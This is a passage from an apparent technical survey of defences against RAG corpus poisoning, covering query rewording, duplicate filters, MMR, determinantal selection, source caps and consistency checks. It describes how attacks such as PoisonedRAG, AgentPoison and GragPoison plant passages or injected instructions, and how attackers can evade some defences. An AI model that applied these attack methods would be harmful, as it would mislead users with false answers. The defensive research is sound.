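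On Natural Questions, rewording the query cut the success rate of only one attack, AgentPoison, by more than five points, and it made five others more successful. Rewording reduced attack success more on MS-MARCO, but preventing the attacker's answer did not always restore the right one. The white-box planted-instruction attack succeeded 15 points less often there, while correct answers rose only from 5% to 9%. For black-box PoisonedRAG, correct answers rose from 6% to 14%.

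Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed CorruptRAG to work with a single planted passage per question. In RSB's test of CorruptRAG-AK on Natural Questions, however, poisoned passages filled nearly all of the top five results, so there must have been several per question. The benchmark therefore shows how several such passages fare when the query is reworded, but leaves the single-passage case open.

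### Attacks that never depended on the wording

PoisonedRAG starts from a known question, whereas POISONCRAFT assumes the attacker has no access to users' queries or their topics. It optimises planted passages against a sample of likely questions, so that the system answers correctly but also recommends a website chosen by the attacker. Rewording the query should do little against these passages, because they are meant to match many different questions.

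Shao and colleagues tested paraphrasing with Contriever and k = 5. On Natural Questions, the share of queries that retrieved a poisoned passage rose from 37.7% to 39.3% after paraphrasing, and attack success rose from 31.9% to 33.2%. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded for 96.4% of queries with or without paraphrasing.

SimCSE, another embedding model, was more sensitive to paraphrasing. Attack success fell from 15.2% to 11.8% on Natural Questions and from about 68% to 55% on HotpotQA. An operator can't assume that a result from one retriever will hold for another, even with the same attack, corpus and paraphrasing method.

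*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that rewording the query did very little against its attack, GragPoison. GraphRAG uses a language model to extract entities and their relations from the corpus, then answers questions from the resulting graph. GragPoison plants text that adds false relations to this graph. For example, one false relation about how the Stuxnet malware operates can corrupt answers about both detecting and mitigating it.

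Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases per query and averaged the results. Attack success fell by 1.5 points from 91.1% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, and by 2.9 points from 83.5% on medical questions. It did not fall on geographical questions (81.1%) or cyber-security questions (98.2%). They explain that a paraphrase asks about the same entities and relations. For example, the paraphrase "Which mitigation method can mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" still leads to Stuxnet and the false relation attached to it.

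The same experiments offer some evidence about rewording the corpus, which Zou and colleagues had rejected as too expensive. When GraphRAG builds its graph, its language model rewords the source text and may omit parts of it. PoisonedRAG succeeded for 88.4% of MuSiQue questions against an ordinary RAG system but only 57.6% against GraphRAG. On the other three datasets, the gap was 11 to 29 percentage points. Rewording is only part of the explanation, because GraphRAG also favours entities with many connections, and a newly planted entity has few. GragPoison shows that an attacker who plans for this kind of indexing can still succeed.

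An attacker who expects paraphrasing can plant passages in several wordings. In a benchmark of these polymorphic attacks, at least one poisoned passage always survived paraphrasing.

### What rewording does weaken

AgentPoison works only when the query contains its computed trigger. A model asked to restate the question may drop or change the trigger, which moves the query's vector away from the planted passages. In RSB, rewording reduced attack success on HotpotQA from 100% to 25% and raised the share of questions answered correctly from zero to 68%. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, attack success fell from 100% to 19%. But on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time.

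Some of the remaining refusals may be unrelated to the attack. Zhang and colleagues chose target questions that the system answered in their original wording, but did not screen the reworded versions. Phantom's passages never reached the top five on HotpotQA under the original wording, yet 15% of the reworded questions ended in refusal. If a similar share of AgentPoison's 25% was also unrelated to the attack, rewording stopped the attack more thoroughly than the 25% refusal rate indicates. The two attacks use different triggers, so the comparison is only approximate.

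These results are better than those from AgentPoison's original tests on agents, where rephrasing did no better than a perplexity filter. The rewriters may have kept different amounts of the trigger, which could explain the difference. A model told to preserve every detail may carry a strange phrase over into its paraphrase. A fluent injected instruction may also survive, because paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning. For attacks that add text to the query, it is therefore safer to strip the suspect text first and reword what remains.

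Optimising a passage for one exact wording doesn't reliably make it sensitive to rewording. Some sensitivity would be expected, because the optimisation chooses words that bring the passage's vector closer to a single query vector, and some of that gain may disappear when the query changes. The MS-MARCO results fit this expectation. White-box planted instructions lost 15 points there, against 3 for the black-box version that copies the question, and white-box PoisonedRAG lost 13, against 8 for its black-box version. On Natural Questions, though, none of the optimised passages that promote a false answer lost more than 3 points in RSB, and in Zou and colleagues' test the white-box attack lost less than the black-box one.

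Rewording the query worked better in some of the RSB corpora with extra passages supporting the right answers. On MS-MARCO, it cut CorruptRAG-AK's success rate from 66% to 40% with five such passages per question, and from 44% to 18% with thirty. With thirty, correct answers also rose from 36% to 67%. With five extra passages, the attack's success rate fell from 48% to 19% on BoolQ, but only from 50% to 42% on Natural Questions.

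The calculation above suggests why. When many clean passages score nearly as high as the poisoned ones, a modest shift in the query can overturn the poisoned passages' small leads. However, the extra passages also opened with the original question, so rewording took the same advantage away from them and the poisoned passages. Real supporting passages don't copy the question, so they would start further behind the poisoned ones but might lose less when the wording changes.

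Chat systems already reword questions for another reason. A follow-up such as "And who directed it?" is too ambiguous to use for retrieval on its own, so the system rewrites it using the conversation so far. Zhang and colleagues found that poisoning attacks became less effective in simulated five-turn conversations, which they attribute to this rewriting. Another possible explanation is that some conversations contained facts that helped the generator answer correctly despite the poisoned passages. They created each conversation from the target question and its correct answer, and gave the generator the whole conversation along with the retrieved passages.

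### The cost to legitimate questions

Phantom's results also give the best available indication of how much rewording lowers accuracy when no attack is working. Before rewording, the system answered 97% to 99% of these questions correctly on all five standard datasets, and none of Phantom's passages reached the top five. After rewording, accuracy fell to 69% on Natural Questions, 75% on MS-MARCO, 81% on SQuAD, 84% on HotpotQA and 90% on BoolQ.

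The most likely explanation is that the search with the new wording missed the passages that held the answer (lower recall). When Zhang and colleagues added five supporting passages per question to the Natural Questions corpus, rewording lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. A typical service should expect smaller losses than those in the datasets without added passages. The questions contained an added trigger word, which may have made them awkward to paraphrase, and the screening favoured questions that worked well in their original form. RSB doesn't report whether rewording brought some of Phantom's passages into the results. An operator would need to compare original and reworded questions on a corpus known to be clean.

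Rewording a query can change its meaning. Shao and colleagues' paper includes the question "Who played Tibbs on In the Heat of the Night?", and a rewriter that doesn't recognise the title might ask who played Tibbs on a hot night. Other paraphrases might drop a version number, replace an exact error code with "an access problem", or turn "Which of these drugs is not safe with warfarin?" into a question about drugs that are safe. Questions about rare products and internal project names are particularly at risk, because the rewriter may not know the terms and the corpus may hold only one relevant page.

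A system can limit this damage with a few checks:

1. Strip any injected text before rewording.
2. Mark the names, numbers, codes and quoted titles that must stay the same.
3. Generate the paraphrase and confirm that every marked item is still there.
4. Compare the embeddings of the two wordings, and search with the original if they are too far apart.
5. Give the generator the original question, cleaned of any injected text, so that it doesn't answer a question the user never asked.

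The embedding check will miss some reversals of meaning, since "safe" and "not safe" can produce similar vectors. The checks also weaken the defence, because they preserve the names and technical terms that a poisoned passage can match, and they reject the large changes to the query that would be most likely to push that passage out of the results. Loosening the checks lets the paraphrase change the ranking more, but it also does more harm to the results for legitimate questions.

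Rewording also takes an extra call to a language model, and a system that searches only with the paraphrase can't start searching until that call has finished. Multi-query retrieval can search with the original question in the meantime. One call can produce all the paraphrases, but each needs its own embedding and search.

### Changing the query to test the passages

A different approach keeps the original question and tests how candidate passages score against slightly altered versions of it. The system treats a large drop in a passage's score as a sign that the passage was fitted to a particular query. *ProGRank* (March 2026) uses perturbation in this way.

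A simple version of this defence would rank passages by their lowest score across the original query and several rewordings. Suppose a poisoned passage scores 0.90 for the original query and 0.71, 0.68, 0.73 and 0.70 for four rewordings. A clean passage scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.80 for the same five queries. The poisoned passage ranks first for the original query, but its lowest score is 0.68, compared with 0.77 for the clean passage, so ranking by lowest score puts the clean passage first.

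Replacing the query leaves the system with a single new ranking and no way to check whether it is better than the old one. Perturbing the query provides evidence about each passage by comparing its scores across several variants. A bad paraphrase does less harm if the system uses the spread of those scores rather than the lowest one. The system can also keep the original ranking when all the leading passages are stable, which would avoid the loss of recall for many legitimate questions.

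The approach only works if poisoned passages are less stable than clean ones, and the paraphrasing results suggest that they often are not. In Zou and colleagues' HotpotQA test, poisoned passages filled the whole top five under both wordings. With Contriever as the retriever, POISONCRAFT's passages reached the results slightly more often after rewording. A test based on rank would have found nothing unusual in either case, although a test based on scores might still detect changes too small to affect the ranking. A stability test looks most useful against passages whose similarity to the question comes mainly from optimisation.

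Clean passages can also have unstable scores. A page that answers a question about one error code may score highly only when the query includes that code, so a variant that omits it would make the page look suspicious. Variants need to keep names and codes intact, just as paraphrases do, and an operator should measure how much scores change on clean data before choosing a threshold.

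## Removing duplicates and re-ranking for diversity

Rewording the query leaves most poisoned passages in the top-k. Result-diversity methods keep the query unchanged and filter the retrieved passages instead. The simplest methods delete exact or near copies, while re-ranking methods choose k passages that match the query without being too similar to one another.

### Fetching more than k passages

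Any method that acts on retrieved passages needs the retriever to over-fetch, that is, to return more passages than the model will be given. If the retriever returns only five passages and all five are poisoned, a diversity rule can reorder them but cannot replace them.

If an attacker plants N near-identical passages that all outrank the clean ones, and a rule keeps only one, the retriever must return at least N + k − 1 candidates to fill the other k − 1 places with clean passages. With five poisoned passages and k = 5, that is nine candidates. If the attacker plants fifty, a pool of fifty candidates contains no clean passages. Instead of using a fixed pool, the system can fetch further batches until it has k sufficiently different passages, but each batch takes time and brings in less relevant text.

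Over-fetching differs from giving the generator more passages to read. Zou and colleagues tested a larger context against PoisonedRAG, with up to fifty passages in the prompt and five planted per question. At fifty passages, about 10% of the context was poisoned, but the attack still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions in the black-box version and 43% in the white-box version. Success rose further when the attacker planted more passages.

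### Exact copies

To find exact copies, a system computes a hash of each passage, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others. It keeps a passage d only if

H(d) ≠ H(d′) for every passage d′ already kept

where H is the hash function, usually SHA-256. Changing one character changes the hash, so it helps to standardise capitals, spaces and punctuation beforehand. The check is cheap enough to run on the whole corpus during indexing, where the size of the candidate pool doesn't matter.

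Zou and colleagues ran this check against both versions of PoisonedRAG on three datasets. All six attack success rates stayed the same, between 90% and 99%. Although the black-box passages share an opening, GPT-4 wrote each false account separately, so no two passages were identical. Shao and colleagues also found no change in POISONCRAFT's success rates across two datasets and two retrievers.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, found one case where the check did work. They attacked a system whose corpus and queries consist of paired images and texts, planting five pairs for each target query. The defence hashed the images and deleted pairs with repeated ones. In one version of the attack, all five pairs reuse the image from the user's query, so only one survived. On InfoSeek, a collection of questions about pictures, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 54% and accuracy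 rose from 2% to 42%. On OVEN, a similar collection, success fell only from 96% to 78%, and accuracy rose from 2% to 12%. The defence had no effect on the other version, which generates and slightly alters a separate image for each pair.

Those figures are the most direct evidence of what happens when a defence reduces an attack to a single copy. The remaining copy still misled the model more than half the time. The rates may be lower for text, because the surviving pair contained the exact image from the query, a closer match than most planted texts would be.

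### Near copies

Word-overlap filters treat a passage as a set of short word sequences, or shingles. If two passages have shingle sets A and B, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The filter goes down the ranking and drops any passage whose similarity to one already kept exceeds a threshold, perhaps 0.8. This catches copies with a few changed words or reordered sentences.

Duplicate removal based on shingle overlap can easily miss passages that share only an opening. If two passages begin with the same ten-word question and each continues with forty words of its own, each has 48 three-word shingles, of which 8 are shared. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore 8/88, or about 0.09. Two accounts of the same false claim would also repeat some names and phrases, but this probably wouldn't raise the similarity to the 0.8 threshold.

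Checking a pool of fifty candidates for duplicates means comparing 1,225 pairs. The Natural Questions corpus of 2.68 million passages has about 3.6 trillion pairs, so a corpus-wide check needs an approximation such as MinHash. MinHash applies many hash functions to each passage's shingles and records the lowest value from each function. The share of these values that two passages have in common estimates their Jaccard similarity, and grouping passages by shared values avoids comparing every pair.

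An embedding filter compares meaning instead of wording. It drops d if

cos(E(d), E(d′)) > τ for some passage d′ already kept

where E is the embedding model and τ the threshold. This can catch paraphrases with few words in common, but the right τ varies with the embedding model and the subject. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, count two passages as near duplicates above a cosine of 0.95. On FiQA, a set of finance questions, they found no pairs above that level, yet by another measure the ten highest-ranked passages amounted to only 3.5 distinct ones. A threshold low enough to thin out that kind of crowding would delete many legitimate passages.

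Near-copy filters can also help an attacker. "The maximum dose is 5 mg" and "The maximum dose is 50 mg" are almost identical, and their embeddings may be very close. If the false one ranks higher, the filter keeps it and deletes the true one as a copy. An attacker could exploit this by changing one fact in a genuine passage and getting the altered version to rank above the original. A safer filter compares numbers, names and negations first, and keeps both passages if any of these differ.

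### Maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) has no fixed cut-off. It picks passages one at a time, each time taking the candidate d with the highest value of

λ · rel(d) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, s)

where rel(d) is the similarity of d to the query, and the maximum is over the passages s already chosen. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, MMR is ordinary ranking by relevance, and lower values penalise similarity more heavily. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, both include it as an option.

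Suppose k = 5 and the retriever has fetched nine candidates. Five are poisoned, with relevance 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86. Four are clean, with relevance 0.80, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.72. Any two poisoned passages have a similarity of 0.95, and any two clean passages have a similarity of 0.60. The similarity between a clean passage and a poisoned one is 0.55.

Nothing has been chosen yet when MMR fills the first place, so there is no penalty and the poisoned passage with relevance 0.90 wins. For the second place at λ = 0.5, the best remaining poisoned passage scores

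0.5 × 0.89 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.030

and the best clean passage scores

0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.125

The clean passage wins. After that, the penalty for each remaining clean passage is based on its 0.60 similarity to the one chosen. The table shows the best poisoned and clean scores at each step, with the winner in brackets. In the last column, the poisoned passages have a similarity of only 0.60 to one another.

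| Place | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5, varied poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450, 0.400 (poison) | 0.630, 0.560 (poison) | 0.810, 0.720 (poison) | 0.450, 0.400 (poison) |
| 2 | −0.030, 0.125 (clean) | 0.338, 0.395 (clean) | 0.706, 0.665 (poison) | 0.145, 0.125 (poison) |
| 3 | −0.030, 0.090 (clean) | 0.338, 0.366 (clean) | 0.697, 0.665 (poison) | 0.140, 0.125 (poison) |
| 4 | −0.030, 0.075 (clean) | 0.338, 0.345 (clean) | 0.688, 0.665 (poison) | 0.135, 0.125 (poison) |
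| 5 | −0.030, 0.060 (clean) | 0.338, 0.324 (poison) | 0.679, 0.665 (poison) | 0.130, 0.125 (poison) |
| Poisoned passages kept | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Another poisoned passage beats a clean one whenever

λ · (difference in relevance) > (1 − λ) · (difference in similarity penalty)

Small changes in λ can therefore have a large effect on the result. At λ = 0.8, MMR keeps four of the five poisoned passages, compared with two at 0.7.

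MMR limits duplicate passages but does not check whether a passage is true. It always selects the most relevant candidate first, so if that candidate is poisoned, no value of λ above zero will remove it. If the poisoned passages differ from one another as much as the clean ones do, the diversity penalty does not favour the clean ones, and the poisoned passages keep every place because their relevance scores are higher.

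### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) scores whole sets of passages. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling DPPs for RAG*, give the probability of choosing a set Y as

P(Y) = det(L_Y) / det(L + I)

L is the matrix of similarities between all candidates, L_Y is its submatrix for the passages in Y, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant det(L_Y) is the squared volume spanned by the passages' vectors. Vectors pointing in nearly the same direction span little volume, so sets of near copies get a low probability.

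To take the query into account, a system multiplies each entry of L by the relevance weights q of the two passages concerned. For two passages with a cosine similarity of s, the determinant becomes

q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²)

The last factor is 0.0975 for two passages with a similarity of 0.95, and 0.6975 for two with a similarity of 0.55. Finding the exact best set of k passages takes too long for large pools, so systems usually add one passage at a time, choosing whichever increases the determinant most.

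With relevance itself as the weight, this greedy procedure keeps one poisoned passage and all four clean ones from the MMR example, without any λ to set. If the poisoned passages have a similarity of only 0.60 to one another, it keeps four of them and one clean passage, which takes the last place by only 0.363 to 0.359, while MMR at λ = 0.5 keeps five poisoned ones. The most relevant poisoned passage again comes first. MMR compares each candidate only with the most similar passage already chosen, whereas a DPP considers all the chosen passages together, so it can also penalise a passage that resembles none of them closely but mostly combines what they contain.

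### The missing test against poisoning

No published study appears to have tested MMR against corpus poisoning, and the same may be true of determinantal selection. The claim that either method protects a RAG system therefore comes from calculations like those above and from experiments with harmless copies.

Brouillette and colleagues ran the most useful of those experiments. They added sentence-shuffled copies of candidate passages while keeping the pool the same size, and drew half of the copies from passages containing needed evidence. They tested MMR and a greedy DPP on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs two supporting articles. With the largest number of copies, ranking by relevance retrieved 52.6% of the supporting articles available in the pool, compared with 74.6% for MMR at λ = 0.7 and 72.1% for the DPP. This suggests that re-ranking for diversity can recover evidence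 that copies have crowded out. But the copies made no false claims, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a generator would base its answer on a poisoned passage that remains after re-ranking.

Defences built against poisoning tend to use signals other than duplication or diversity. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026), a perturbation method, re-ranks passages by how unstable the retriever's internal gradients are, and *GuardRAG* (2026) filters suspect passages after retrieval.

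### What diversity costs on clean queries

On the original HotpotQA pools, without added copies, every standard diversity method made the results worse. The table shows these losses next to the number of poisoned passages each method kept in the example with near-identical poison. The example's numbers are invented, so the comparison is only a rough guide. "Evidence found" is the share of the available supporting articles that reached the top five. The last column is the share of answers from Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, that exactly matched the reference.

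| Selection | Poison kept in the example | Evidence found | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 5 | 78.7% | 50.8% |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 5 | 78.0% | 50.3% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 2 | 72.8% | 47.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 58.6% | 41.6% |
| Greedy DPP | 1 | 69.1% | 45.9% |

The setting that barely lowers answer accuracy also leaves all the poisoned passages in place. Using MMR to reduce them to one lowers accuracy on clean queries by about nine points, although the protection matters only during an attack. In the example, the DPP also leaves only one poisoned passage but lowers accuracy by about five points.

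Most of the loss comes from weaker passages. One HotpotQA question needed the articles "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Ranking by relevance returned five Birthday Honours lists from different years and missed "George V". MMR at λ = 0.5 kept the right list and replaced the others with Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and the Marquess of Bath, but it still missed "George V".

The damage can be much greater when the right passage closely resembles the query. In ArguAna, the task is to find the best counter-argument to a given argument, and the two usually have similar embeddings. MMR at λ = 0.5 cut the ranking score nDCG@10 from 38.3 to 0.2 on a 100-point scale, and the DPP cut it to 1.0. MMR still hurt retrieval when Brouillette and colleagues used stronger relevance scores from a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and passage together. The share of gold passages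 found fell from 89.6% to 84.6% on HotpotQA and from 90.6% to 71.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that need several facts.

Diversity re-ranking can also remove corroborating passages, which protected the system in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Suppose one poisoned passage has relevance 0.90 and four correct ones have relevance 0.80, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.72. The correct passages have a similarity of 0.95 to one another and 0.55 to the poisoned one. The pool also contains several off-topic passages with relevance 0.50 and a similarity of 0.50 to everything else. Ranking by relevance gives the generator four correct passages and one false one. MMR at λ = 0.5 chooses the poisoned passage and then the best correct one. The next correct passage scores 0.39 − 0.475 = −0.085, while an off-topic passage scores 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so off-topic passages take the last three places. The generator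 now receives only one correct passage alongside the false one, so the diversity rule has made the evidence worse in this case of a single planted passage.

A duplicate filter is also likely to delete neighbouring chunks of a document. Many systems split documents into overlapping windows so that no sentence is cut off from its context. If each window has 60 words and shares 45 with the next, two neighbours have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.59 on three-word shingles. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would delete the second window, even if its 15 new words contain the exception to a rule or the last step of a procedure. Merging neighbouring windows before comparing passages avoids this.

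### When diversity improves answers

Diversity helps most when a question needs several pieces of evidence and the candidate pool contains many near copies. Brouillette and colleagues measured how many near copies the pool must contain before diversity helps. The table's first column shows the share of candidate pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and the other columns show the share of available HotpotQA evidence found.

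| Near-duplicate pairs | Relevance only | MMR, λ = 0.7 | Switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% |
| 0.12% | 76.7% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.30% | 71.1% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| 1.2% | 54.5% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| 14.7% | 52.6% | 74.6% | 74.3% |

MMR starts to outperform ranking by relevance when somewhere between 0.12% and 0.30% of candidate pairs are near-duplicates. In a pool of 100 candidates, which has 4,950 pairs, that is between about 6 and 15 pairs. Five near-identical poisoned passages would make ten such pairs, which is within that range.

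The generated answers followed the same pattern. When the pool contained the most copies, MMR raised the share of exact answers from 41.7% to 47.8% on HotpotQA and from 49.5% to 55.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Without copies, MMR lowered it by 3.2 and 4.1 points respectively. Each figure comes from a single run. On SciFact, where 92% of the queries have only one relevant document, tuned MMR made no significant difference to retrieval, however many copies the pool contained.

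Ordinary document splitting can create enough repetition for diversity to improve retrieval. With windows that overlapped by 75%, tuned MMR raised the share of evidence found on MuSiQue's multi-fact questions from 73.2% to 85.0%, and the DPP raised it to 86.1%. On HotpotQA, MMR gained only 1.6 points and the DPP lost 4.1. The gains may be overstated, because the test counted any window from a supporting passage, even one that omitted the answer. It therefore also could not detect whether a neighbouring window that the answer depended on had been lost.

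Training can help a determinantal point process (DPP) select passages that add useful variety rather than irrelevant ones. Sun and colleagues tested four embedding models on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles that need two to four pieces of evidence. They selected four passages from twenty candidates. Ranking by relevance found 40% to 45% of the evidence, while an untrained DPP found only 19% to 22% because it gave every candidate the same relevance weight and so did not favour passages that matched the question. With relevance weights from a cross-encoder, the untrained DPP found 48% to 50%, but ranking by the cross-encoder alone found 62% to 63%.

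Sun and colleagues then trained a small network to adjust the passage vectors so that sets of complementary evidence would have larger determinants than sets of redundant passages. This raised the share of evidence found to 54–59% without the cross-encoder and 64–69% with it. But when the system kept ten passages and used the cross-encoder, recall rose for two embedding models and fell for the other two. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so a service with different documents might gain less.

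Another way to reduce the cost is to use a milder penalty. Brouillette and colleagues propose RNG-Score, which ranks passages from lowest to highest by

d(q, w) + Σ max(0, d(q, w) − d(v, w) + γ)

Here d is one minus the cosine similarity, w is the candidate, and the sum covers every passage v that is closer to the query q than w is. The margin γ controls the strength of the penalty. On clean HotpotQA pools, the tuned version did as well as ranking by relevance, and even the worst setting lost only 3.9 points of evidence. When there were many copies, the method recovered about 65%, less than MMR. With γ = 0, it would keep two poisoned passages in the example with near-identical poison. It doesn't penalise exact copies for resembling each other, so hashing has to remove them first.

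### Turning diversity on only when needed

The "switching rule" in the table uses ranking by relevance unless the top-k contains too much repetition, and then uses MMR at λ = 0.7. It measures repetition with the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct passages the selection amounts to:

T = exp(−Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ)

The μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the selected passages' similarity matrix, divided by k. T is 1 if all the passages are identical and k if they have nothing in common. The rule turns MMR on when T is lower than the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. HotpotQA questions need two, and the rule changed the selection for 0.7% of queries on clean pools and 92.9% on the most repetitive ones. The calculation takes about 20 microseconds per query for five passages.

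The five near-identical poisoned passages in the MMR example have a T of about 1.25, so the rule would turn MMR on for a question that needs two pieces of evidence. If their mutual similarity were 0.60, T would be about 2.9 and the rule would leave all five in place.

The rule doesn't protect single-fact questions. A question such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" needs only one piece of evidence, and T can't be lower than 1, so MMR never turns on. This is reasonable for retrieval quality, since copies of a good passage do little harm when one passage is enough, but PoisonedRAG targets this kind of question. An operator who wants protection could set the threshold at 2 for every query, after checking how often legitimate single-fact questions fall below it. MMR would then also remove some of the corroborating passages for those questions.

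## Requiring different sources, viewpoints and retrieval methods

MMR and duplicate filters do little against planted passages that differ from one another. A system can also limit how many passages come from one source, check whether the results lean towards one view, or rank passages by two methods that are hard to manipulate at the same time.

### Caps on passages per source

A source cap works down the ranked candidates and keeps a passage only if the results hold fewer than c passages from the same source, which can be a web domain, an author or an account. To fill all k places in the results, an attacker needs at least k/c separate identities, rounded up. With k = 10 and c = 2, an attacker needs five identities to fill every place and three to take a majority of six. Without a cap, one identity could take all ten.

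The cap requires the system to retrieve more candidates than it will use. Even then, if one domain supplies all fifty candidates, the cap keeps two and leaves eight of the ten places empty. The cap also allows at least one passage from every source, so it doesn't stop an attack that needs only one.

Web search engines have used similar limits. In June 2019, Google announced that people would usually see no more than two listings from one site among the top results (Newcomb, 2019, *Google Is Changing Its Search Results. Here's What to Expect*). Search Engine Land's *Google Showing More Results Per Domain For More Queries* describes an earlier limit of two per domain on the first page. Google presented the 2019 change as a way to show people more sources, so it is a precedent for such limits but not evidence that they stop poisoning.

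The definition of a source matters as much as the number. Google generally counts subdomains as part of the main site, according to Search Engine Journal. This prevents a domain owner from gaining extra places in the results by creating more subdomains. But on a blog-hosting service, each subdomain may belong to a different writer, and grouping them would make thousands of unrelated people share two places.

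Domain caps cause a worse problem when many sources share a site. Every passage in PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions corpus comes from Wikipedia, so a cap of two per domain would leave the generator with only two passages for any question. If both were poisoned, the cap would have removed all the genuine evidence. A corpus like that needs a cap per article or per editor.

A cap also removes good evidence when one authoritative source contains most of the answer. If eight of the ten best passages about a drug come from its official leaflet, a cap of two replaces six of them with weaker ones. Google allows for this by showing more than two results from a site when its systems rate that site as especially relevant. Gizmodo Australia's *Google's Tweaking Search Results So You Won't Get Bombarded* (2019) gives the example of searching for an article on a particular website.

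No published study appears to have measured this loss in a RAG system. An operator can measure it by testing questions whose answers are in a single document and comparing clean accuracy with and without the cap. Exempting approved sources would avoid the loss, but an attacker who got text into an exempt source could then fill every place in the retrieved results.

### Cheap identities and verified provenance

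The cost of filling the context is the number of identities needed multiplied by the price of each. If accounts are free and a script can register them, creating five takes little more effort than creating one. Lowering the cap to one passage per source raises the number needed from five to ten, which hardly hinders such an attacker but halves the space available to each honest source. Polymorphic sybil poisoning goes further by combining many false identities with varied wording.

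Verified provenance makes identities harder to obtain. It is a checkable record of who published a passage, such as a publisher's digital signature or an edit made under an employee's login. The system can then apply the cap to each verified source and let all unverified sources share one allowance. With k = 10, a cap of two and a shared allowance of two, an attacker with unlimited free accounts gets at most two places and would need four verified identities to fill the other eight.

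This disadvantages honest but unverified sites, which compete for the same two places. Verification also establishes only who published a passage, so a false statement from a hijacked account or a real employee still passes.

### Search rank as a sign of reliability

Where nobody can verify publishers, a position near the top of a web search may serve as a substitute. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that attackers find such positions hard to win because search companies have spent two decades fighting manipulation. Their defence looks for agreement among passages and uses rank to settle ties:

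1. The generator answers the question from each passage separately, and the system drops passages that don't contain an answer.
2. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
3. The system finds the largest set of passages with no contradictions between them.
4. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages.
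5. The generator answers again from that set alone.

For example, if passages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are 1, 2 and 5, the system keeps 1, 2 and 3. With ten passages, the procedure takes eleven calls to the generator and up to 45 comparisons.

Shen and colleagues replaced one of ten retrieved passages with text containing an injected instruction. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, accuracy without a defence fell from 66.6% to 31.2% when they replaced the first passage and to 41% when they replaced the tenth. With the defence, it fell from 66% to 59.6% and 65.4%, respectively.

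For longer lists, they draw twenty pairs of passages at random, favouring high ranks, and compare the answers from each pair. In their tests with fifty passages, each rank had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. The fiftieth passage therefore had about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the pairs, which explains most of the method's success against attacks at that position. The first passage appeared in nearly four of the twenty pairs on average. When that passage was poisoned, Mistral-7B's biographies scored 57.5 out of 100 with the defence and 67.9 without it.

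When k is large, the chosen set is provably very likely to contain no poisoned passage, provided the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and the comparison model rarely errs. For this guarantee to hold with eight genuine passages out of ten, the model must report a false contradiction between genuine answers less than about 6% of the time. The model that Shen and colleagues used mislabels about 9% of pairs on a standard test, though only some of those errors are false contradictions.

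The argument about rank doesn't apply to an ordinary embedding retriever, which ranks passages by their similarity to the query. Corpus poisoning raises that similarity, so breaking ties by rank would favour the attacker. If poisoned passages outnumber the genuine ones and agree with each other, they also form the largest consistent set.

### True but one-sided passages

An attacker can also distort an answer by planting factually correct passages that all argue for the same side and crowd opposing views out of the top-k. *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) describes such an attack. The attacker writes passages with a range of opinions on a question, picks the most extreme, and produces more that take the same position. The attacker needs no access to the retriever, the generator or the existing corpus.

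Fact-checking doesn't help. An automated checker supported 73% to 79% of the verifiable sentences in the planted passages, compared with 63% in genuine ones.

To measure slant, Wu and Saxena take a set of passages on the question and find the direction u in which their embeddings differ most. A text's slant is then

PS(d) = u · E(d)

where E(d) is its embedding. They report how far an attack moves the answers' slant as a percentage of its average size without an attack. This is a convenient measure but an indirect one, because the largest difference between passages may not be the dispute that readers care about.

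The main test used 452 open-ended questions, 4,662 Wikipedia pages and k = 5. The table gives results with ten planted passages per question. Cells with two figures show results for slants in opposite directions. SMART is a determinantal method that also accounts for contradictions between passages, and BiasDef is Wu and Saxena's own filter.

| Defence | Planted share of top five | Relevant passages found, no attack | Relevant passages found, attack | Shift in answers |
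|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98%, 97% | 64% | 1%, 2% | 132%, 203% |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 27%, 29% | 34% | 34%, 34% | 85%, 139% |
| SMART | 23%, 23% | 35% | 37%, 36% | 68%, 100% |
| BiasDef | 16%, 14% | 55% | 40%, 41% | 29%, 22% |

These are rare direct tests of diversity re-ranking against planted text, although the text was true. MMR cut the planted passages from nearly five to fewer than two, but the answers still shifted considerably. One reason is that a single planted passage moved undefended answers by 67% or 92%, depending on the direction. A cap of one passage per source would leave that passage in place.

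BiasDef works on twenty candidates:

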